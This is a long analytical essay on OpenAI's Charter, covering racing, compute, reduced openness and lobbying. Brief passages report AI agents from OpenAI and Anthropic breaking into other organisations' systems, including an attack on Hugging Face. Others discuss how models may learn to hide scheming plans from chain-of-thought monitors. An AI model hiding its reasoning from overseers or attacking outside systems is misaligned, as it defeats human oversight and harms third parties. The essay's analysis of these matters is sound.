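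No rival can demand OpenAI's help, because none has signed a contract that entitles it to any. Even if the attorneys general have some power over the Charter, a court would struggle to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise with so many undefined terms. The promise could still matter without a lawsuit, because employees and directors could cite it when arguing over whether to keep competing, as long as they believed OpenAI still meant it.

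Competition law is a more awkward obstacle because keeping the promise might be illegal. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as one in which a company leaves the market to another. Regulators can also block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. OpenAI could usually decide on its own to stop training new models, since the law doesn't force a company to compete. The risk comes from the "case-by-case agreements" it expects to make with the rival. Courts generally treat joint research more leniently, so a narrow agreement to share safety work would carry much less legal risk than a merger. For anything larger, the companies would probably want the government's approval first, and one way to get it would be a joint project set up by governments, as OpenAI suggested in 2023.

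The objection that several rivals may be level at once is harder to answer. OpenAI wrote the Charter as if one project would be in front. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a third company could finish in August. Even if OpenAI stopped, the leader couldn't test until September without risking that the third company would finish first. OpenAI would have given up its own position and removed only part of the pressure on the leader to rush. Stopping might even make things worse if OpenAI was more careful than the company that took its place.

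OpenAI could still help in that situation by using its staff and computing power to support the most careful of the leading companies, which might give that company enough of a lead to finish its tests. Or the leading companies could all make the same promise, so that each would stop competing with whichever was ahead, but they would first have to agree on which one that was.

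## Does safety require OpenAI to lead in capabilities?

A company that has fallen far behind a rival gives up little if it stops competing, and it has little help to offer. OpenAI's promise to assist another project therefore depends partly on the Charter's next principle, that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Under "Technical leadership" in the Charter, OpenAI says it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, but not that it must be first. A laboratory can be on the cutting edge while two others are slightly ahead of it. OpenAI says it will "strive to lead" only in areas that fit its mission and expertise. There is a much stronger case for staying close to the frontier than for leading it.

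### The argument in four premises

OpenAI gives its conclusion in the Charter but little of the reasoning. Somebody who wants AGI to be safe needs something like these premises to conclude that OpenAI should build it:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not OpenAI tries.
2. Organizations at the frontier have far more influence than others over norms, policy and safety practice.
3. OpenAI is more careful than whoever would take its place.
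4. OpenAI's participation doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain from its influence and care.

Well-funded rivals with the same goal, as Google already was in 2018, are good evidence that somebody will build AGI even if OpenAI doesn't. Evidence that governments could halt the work, or that other laboratories were mostly following OpenAI, would count against that claim. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. But even if somebody else would eventually build AGI, OpenAI could still make it arrive much sooner. If AGI would have come ten years later without OpenAI, safety researchers have ten fewer years to work before it arrives.

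The premise about influence would be stronger if safety methods spread from a leading laboratory to the rest of the field. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives two examples that grew out of work on capabilities: training models on people's judgments of their answers, which was key to the early AI assistants, and monitoring a model's chain of thought. Successes by outsiders would weaken the premise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware changed the legal duties of OpenAI's directors without having AI models of their own. Technical work is harder to do from outside, but Apollo Research studied scheming by getting access to other companies' models, so safety researchers need access to a frontier model but don't necessarily need to build one.

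Whether safety requires OpenAI to lead depends partly on whether it is more careful than the companies that would take its place. In 2018 the founders had Google in mind. If OpenAI closed today, its researchers and data centers would probably go to Google, Anthropic and a few others. OpenAI's record doesn't show that it is more careful than those companies. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organizations' systems.

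Every laboratory can also argue that it should lead because it would be more careful than the others. Musk wanted a competitor to Google, and Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Each new company run by people who believed this has added a competitor to the race.

### Computing power as a strategy

Around 2017, OpenAI's leaders decided that they needed to buy more computing power. Pachocki writes that they had seen consistent returns from scaling up several research projects and believed more computing power was "the only way for us to be at the frontier". According to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million, far less than they now thought they needed.

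About five weeks after publishing the Charter, OpenAI released the data behind this view. *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many calculations went into training well-known AI systems, from the image recognizer AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The number used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

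The largest training runs in 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in such runs was growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a $5 million machine would give way to a $5 billion one within three years unless chips got cheaper. A nonprofit living on donations couldn't keep up. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called that sum "petty cash" next to what OpenAI would need.

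Growth was slower over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months.

The 2018 analysis is good evidence that a laboratory needed a lot of money to stay at the frontier, but weaker evidence that the frontier would have moved as fast without OpenAI. OpenAI attributed the growth in computing power mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and from 2019 OpenAI was one of the biggest spenders.

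OpenAI at first raised capital without selling products. In the same 2019 announcement, it said it could build the most value by working "exclusively" on new technology, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. It began selling access to its models in 2020.

### The spare-compute argument

In 2023 OpenAI made a stronger claim, that reaching AGI early could itself be safer. In a statement copied to a forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from the first AGI to something far more powerful. He argued that reaching AGI soon would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power not yet used to train the most advanced models.

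Suppose the first AGI takes 10,000 chips to train. If the largest data center has about that many, training a model with 100 times as much compute has to wait for more hardware. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that takes a little over three years, during which people can study the first system and adapt to it. But if researchers don't discover how to build AGI until developers already own a million chips, developers could start training the larger model almost at once.

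*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case in more detail. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones. It also warns that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang, since chips would accumulate while the ban lasted. But it concedes that a slower takeoff might not be worth having less time beforehand. For example, if alignment researchers needed ten more years of basic work, they might prefer ten years before takeoff to three years during it.

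Readers objected as soon as the statement came out. In comments collected in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on training than they did, so a very early AGI would have arrived with a large overhang. Another suspected a "post-hoc rationalization of the thing Sam wanted to do anyway".

OpenAI's later spending gave the second reader more reason for suspicion. The argument is strongest if OpenAI can't affect how fast the world's supply of chips grows, because then the only choice is whether AGI comes before or after the chips. But in early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. One critical response was titled *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500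 billion on data centers over four years. That November, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, says OpenAI owned no significant AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used. By April 2026, Altman was writing about "pushing to build datacenters all around the world". He defended this spending as a way to spread prosperity and didn't repeat the argument about takeoff.

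OpenAI noted in its 2018 analysis that companies could train new models on the much larger fleets of chips they used to run existing ones. A company that serves a billion people therefore has a large reserve of chips for training. OpenAI could reply that these chips aren't spare because ChatGPT's users keep most of them busy, but it could still move them to training if it were willing to disappoint many of its customers.

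The spending also has a business purpose. taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had used its lead in compute as a selling point. Amodei, whose company had spent less, complained that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. A laboratory that wanted only enough capability to be heard on safety would have little reason to advertise its lead over Anthropic, which shares many of its worries.

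### Evidence that OpenAI sped up the race

ChatGPT is the clearest case. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". One commenter on the 2023 statement thought that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened the time to AGI and made coordination worse.

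ChatGPT sped up the race, since it's hard to believe that Google would have declared an emergency without it. How much it did so is less clear, because Google had been building similar chatbots for years and might have released one soon anyway. ChatGPT also showed politicians and the public what AI could do, which OpenAI had given as a reason for releasing models gradually.

In its March 2023 technical paper on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch partly because it worried that a race could lower safety standards.

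OpenAI moved faster once rivals had caught up. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

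Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, so these reports don't prove that OpenAI released anything unsafe. But people still need time to think about a surprising result. The pressure also came from companies that were competing harder partly because of ChatGPT. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared his own "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT.

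OpenAI's spending has sped up research as well as product launches. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian report on an essay by Pachocki, says he attributed OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

Altman came closest to conceding the point in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him saying that if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four, "that would be very bad". No company did more than OpenAI to set the pace of those four years. The premise about not speeding up the race has the most evidence against it of the four.

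### The turn toward pacing in 2026

OpenAI said in 2023 that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an imagined ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. Three years later, OpenAI's leaders began saying that the time to slow down was near.

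In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Pachocki signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

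OpenAI endorsed the idea. It told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, adds that he wanted to do this without appearing to capture regulators or collude with other laboratories, and that he had criticized a 2023 letter calling for a pause for lacking technical detail about what to pause.

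Pachocki went further on September 6, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Six days later, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Altman didn't want to wait for one. In a longer statement, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

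The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shows how little a restriction can slow a company overall. In August, after OpenAI found signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it moved the model into more secure computing environments. Over the next week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction may still have made Astra safer, which was its purpose. The shift also shows that OpenAI can redirect much of its computing power within a week, which makes the distinction between busy and spare chips less important.

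### Whether slowing down depends on leading

In their 2026 statements, OpenAI's leaders did not give up the leadership principle. Pachocki called for extreme caution, but in the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. He called this "the only way to remain at the frontier" but added that he didn't think speeding up the field was the right choice for researchers collectively. On November 30, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence but wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

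These positions are consistent if a laboratory must lead for slowing down to have much effect. If a laboratory in fifth place pauses, the leaders keep advancing. A laboratory that is four months ahead can spend up to four months on safety tests before anyone overtakes it, and its rivals may feel less need to rush if it slows down.

Pachocki also gives a newer reason to keep going, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He calls this the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models, but warns against using it to excuse recklessness. He is right that defenders need good models, especially in cybersecurity. But in July 2026 the dangerous agents were OpenAI's own, and Hugging Face would have been safer that month if OpenAI had been further behind.

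The July letter only partly supports OpenAI's claim that leaders have influence. The signatories work for the companies at the frontier, and they wrote that each company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". If being at the frontier let a laboratory set the industry's norms, the leaders could have set a slower pace themselves. Their position got them attention but not control, because politicians find it hard to dismiss a warning as ignorant when it comes from the people building the technology, but they can still reject it. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported that President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

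Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the others do, so they will slow down only if somebody can punish those who don't. The laboratories' situation may be easier. If each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did too, they would mainly need a way to check on one another. Altman's statements fit the easier case, but a company that intended to race could also make them.

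To give the companies something to check, Pachocki proposed on November 22 that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could monitor AI behavior better. Altman endorsed the idea. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. He favors a measure based on a logarithmic version of perplexity, on which lower scores are better. According to Exame, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and Pachocki thinks unknown new capabilities could appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. But developers can make a model more capable after its first stage of training without changing that score, so a company could respect a limit on the score and still get ahead of its competitors.

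A binding limit would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. It would also remove much of the safety case for leading. If regulators or a treaty controlled the pace of development for everyone, OpenAI would no longer need to lead in order to slow the others down, and a careful laboratory in third place could contribute nearly as much to safety. OpenAI would still have commercial reasons to lead, but it couldn't use the Charter's argument to justify doing so.

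The spare-compute argument suggests that an agreed limit would also have to guard against a sudden jump in capabilities, which OpenAI warned about in 2023. If companies stopped at the limit but kept building data centers, they would have far more computing power when it was lifted, and could then make that jump. Altman has suggested raising limits over time as safety measures and people's own abilities improve, which would help if each increase were small. Limiting the growth of computing power would help more, and OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might agree to do this for training new models. Such a limit would now also have to cover the chips that run ChatGPT, since OpenAI could use those for training.

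## Why did OpenAI publish less, and was safety the reason?

Any agreement to slow AI development would require companies to tell one another, or an inspector, what they are building. OpenAI now tells the public much less about how it builds its models than it did in 2018. It predicted this change in the Charter, citing safety and security concerns.

OpenAI could be right that it would publish less but wrong that safety would be the reason. In the Charter, it also promised to provide public goods, which are things anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a published proof. OpenAI can therefore publish fewer papers and still keep this promise if it provides other public goods.

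Openness can mean sharing papers, weights or information about safety. Other scientists can learn from a research paper how a system works and how they might build a similar one. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the system, alter it and remove its safeguards. Information about safety includes test results, accidents and likely effects on society, and a company can publish much of it without revealing its methods or weights.

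### The 2016 email

More than two years before they wrote the Charter, OpenAI's leaders already expected to become less open. In early January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, pointed Musk to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for his counterarguments. The post dealt with a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes enormously more powerful in a very short time. In comments on the post, which appear in the online archive Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

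He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to answer Musk's claim that it had promised to make its technology open source. In the body of its post, it left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he said that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the omitted part.

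The safety argument for publishing less dates from January 2016, when OpenAI had no products to protect. But the founders also had a selfish reason to be open, because they needed to hire good researchers, who wanted to publish. Once OpenAI could attract them with equity, it had less reason to publish, whether or not its research had become more dangerous.

At least one informed outsider expected OpenAI to become less open for commercial reasons. In March 2018, a month before the Charter came out, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back", according to the court order in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants* (2026).

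### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the full model, saying people could use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It quoted the Charter's forecast in the announcement, then released the weights in stages over the next nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released |
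|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI shared the larger versions early with outside researchers who were studying misuse. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It never released the training data. The delay gained OpenAI less time than it had hoped, because two Brown University graduates built and published their own copy of the full model that August.

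Altman now calls the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He is right about how things turned out, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019, and the public lost little by waiting nine months. This decision fits the Charter's forecast better than any other OpenAI decision to withhold something. OpenAI named a specific danger, looked for evidence of it, and released the weights after finding little.

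In July 2019, OpenAI also accepted a commercial reason for secrecy. Its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI couldn't make that model open source for a year.

In May 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the main sources of its training data. It did not release the weights. In June it began offering access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it chose an API over releasing the model because sales would pay for research, most organizations couldn't afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

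The last reason is a good one, since a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, but OpenAI listed the money first. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's weights, although anyone can now download much more capable models from other companies. Fear of misuse therefore can't explain why OpenAI still withholds the weights, though it may explain why it did so in 2020. After the press reported in September 2020 that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

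### GPT-4 and hidden reasoning

OpenAI stopped publishing its methods with GPT-4, in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report gave test scores and discussed risks but left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the data and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

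The Charter did not give competition as a reason for publishing less, and Sutskever treated competition and safety as separate reasons. One could argue that competition is itself a safety concern, because OpenAI would make a race worse by handing its methods to rivals. This argument has some merit, especially if a rival is careless, but any company could defend any trade secret in the same way.

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani used OpenAI as his example of how AI companies were becoming less transparent, pointing out that it had "open" in its name.

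In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of this reasoning. It wanted to read the raw text for signs that a model was planning to deceive people, and it argued that this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The raw text might then contain things that OpenAI wouldn't want users to see. OpenAI also gave "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the raw text. Rivals can train their own models on a model's reasoning.

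There is a serious safety argument against training the chain of thought. If OpenAI punished a model for writing down a bad plan, the model might learn to leave the plan out and follow it anyway. But OpenAI could leave the chain of thought untrained and still show it to outside researchers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that showed users its full chain of thought, and within weeks OpenAI began to give more detailed summaries of its models' reasoning.

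### The open-weight models of 2025

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights. Days later, Altman said that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. People could use and modify them commercially and read their raw chain of thought, but OpenAI didn't release the training data. OpenAI said it had not trained the chain of thought to look acceptable, and it warned developers not to show it directly to their users. So OpenAI had found a way to share a model's reasoning without making it less useful for monitoring, at least for models weaker than its best.

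In July, OpenAI had delayed the release to run more safety tests. In one set of tests, its researchers imitated an attacker by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that even this version didn't reach the "High" threshold of the Preparedness Framework.

Competition, which had given OpenAI a reason to withhold GPT-4's methods, gave it a reason to publish model weights two years later. Developers who wanted open models were using DeepSeek's and Meta's, so OpenAI gained less by keeping a mid-range model's weights private. The safety tests determined when OpenAI could release the models and could have prevented the release, but they don't explain why it wanted to release them in 2025 and not in 2022.

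### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish research written by its models. In May it shared a disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures in geometry, which it had found while testing an unreleased model. Ten more results followed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

Then, on September 21, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that another internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI had started training it on August 28. The company didn't say which problems, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs.

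AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that OpenAI was consulting, asked the profession how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematics and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, set out what companies should disclose. OpenAI released its manuscripts on October 6 and said it had drawn on this advice. Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

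| What AGMAI asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Gave summaries for 10 of the 372 groups of related results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing |
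| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems and published statistics |
| Use an archive that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking into alternatives |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs |
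| Stop testing advanced problems on models that others can't use | Said it was important to continue |

The table draws on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and on three press reports: The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

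The mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published are a public good, because anyone can read them and reuse them under an open-source license. Publication also exposed mistakes quickly. According to Techno-Science, the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. AGMAI has not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI's omissions make the results harder to judge. An average of three hours is little help in judging the hardest ones, some of which didn't follow OpenAI's standard procedure. One was a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that OpenAI had put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis.

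OpenAI may have a good safety reason to withhold the model, which it says it is "working to responsibly release". A safety reason for withholding the prompts is harder to see. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders can't run that prompt without the model, but a rival might learn something from it.

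Competition seems to have influenced what OpenAI published as well as what it withheld. OpenAI says it tried the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Hindustan Times described such results as an unusual form of marketing for both companies. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter criticizing the rush. AGMAI also asked companies not to use mathematical results to promote their models.

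The release of the manuscripts closely follows Sutskever's 2016 email, since OpenAI shared what its AI produced but not the science behind it. The manuscripts contain a great deal of mathematics and almost nothing about the model that wrote them, whereas in 2018 "most of our AI research" meant papers about how to build AI.

### Whether OpenAI shares more about safety

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. By volume, it now shares far more of this research than it did in 2018. It releases most major models with a system card, a report on the model's risks and safety tests. It has also published its research with Apollo Research on scheming, the rules in its Model Spec, and a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

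OpenAI has not always published a system card at release, though. In February 2025 it sold a research agent called deep research for about three weeks before publishing the agent's system card. Two months later it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

OpenAI also publishes system cards when it releases models, so nothing routinely prompts it to report on a model it uses only internally, such as the one that wrote the mathematics manuscripts. A model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

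*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best independent measurement, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much each discloses about building, testing and selling its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, which put it in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Among the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025.

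The drop overstates the change, because the researchers made several indicators harder in 2025 and added new ones (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A comparison with other companies is fairer, since they all faced the same indicators. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed only two things that Anthropic did not: its rewards for people who report flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI did this badly even though it had cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) says that OpenAI submitted its own report on o3, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's.

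The index covers much more than safety, so a low total doesn't prove that OpenAI hides its safety results. OpenAI got no points for basic information about the model, including its size and design. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a good score means little if the model has already seen the questions.

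OpenAI has therefore partly kept to the second half of its forecast. It tells the public much more about the dangers of its models than it once did, sometimes including things that embarrass it, but people mostly have to take its word for the results.

### The dispute over economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left as a result. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the large study of how people use ChatGPT. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

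OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects, including where disruption might arise, and that the company had expanded this work since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist. According to Wired, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said it also had to build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world and people would expect it to take responsibility for the results.

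Kwon's point is a good reason to do more than publish, but not to publish less, since governments and other companies could also work on solutions if they knew what OpenAI had found. The public can't judge how serious the dispute is without seeing the unpublished work, and much of Wired's account came from unnamed people.

If the account is right, this is the clearest case against OpenAI on the publication clause. Research on jobs is the sort of policy research that OpenAI said would become more important to share, and findings about lost jobs could not help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI did publish the ChatGPT study, which covered who uses its product and for what. A study of which workers might lose their jobs could be more useful to the public but would be much less welcome to OpenAI's customers and investors.

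### Protecting the public and protecting revenue

The case that secrecy protects the public is much stronger now than it was for GPT-2. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking abilities, a criminal group could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI's researchers tried to do with gpt-oss, and run it where nobody could monitor it. OpenAI couldn't take the weights back if it later discovered a danger it had missed. Publishing detailed training methods carries a similar but smaller risk, because a well-funded but careless developer could use them to build a similar model.

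OpenAI's critics can accept all of this and still point to other information it keeps secret. GPT-4's size and the sources of its training data would be of little use to a criminal, but they would help competitors and the authors and publishers who have sued OpenAI over its use of their work. The timing of several decisions also fits a commercial explanation better than a safety one. OpenAI agreed to keep a model closed for a year because Microsoft wanted to sell it, and OpenAI returned to open weights after competitors had made them popular.

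Safety and commercial interest explain different parts of what OpenAI withholds. Safety is reason enough to withhold the weights of its most capable models, and OpenAI would probably be wrong to release them even if it had no revenue to protect. For methods, data and prompts, the commercial explanation is better supported, partly because OpenAI cited competition when it stopped publishing its methods in 2023. The Charter correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but it didn't mention commercial interest, which was probably the main reason its papers changed.

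OpenAI never promised to keep publishing as many papers, and it has met at least the literal terms of its promise to provide public goods by releasing the gpt-oss weights, its safety research and its mathematical work.

OpenAI could do more without helping criminals or competitors by giving sensitive material in confidence to researchers with no stake in the company and letting them publish their conclusions. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

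## How does OpenAI's lobbying record compare with its pledge to cooperate?

The Charter's "Cooperative orientation" section promises to provide public goods and to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". In it, OpenAI also says it wants a global community that works together on the problems AGI will bring.

Later in April 2018, Jack Clark presented the Charter to Congress for OpenAI. The first recommendation in his written testimony was "strong channels for dialogue" between policymakers and AI researchers (OpenAI, 2018).

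Opposing a bill doesn't in itself break OpenAI's pledge to cooperate. OpenAI didn't promise to support any particular law, and a company can cooperate with a legislature while telling it that a bill is bad. A fairer test is whether OpenAI told officials in private what it told the public, gave them information they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and argued with its critics rather than treating them as opponents to defeat.

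### The EU's AI Act

In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. OpenAI didn't want GPT-3 or its image generator, Dall-E 2, to be classed as high risk. It met European Commission officials that June and sent them a seven-page white paper in September. This lobbying became public only when Time magazine published documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

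OpenAI asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted permission to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment, and exemptions for modest uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

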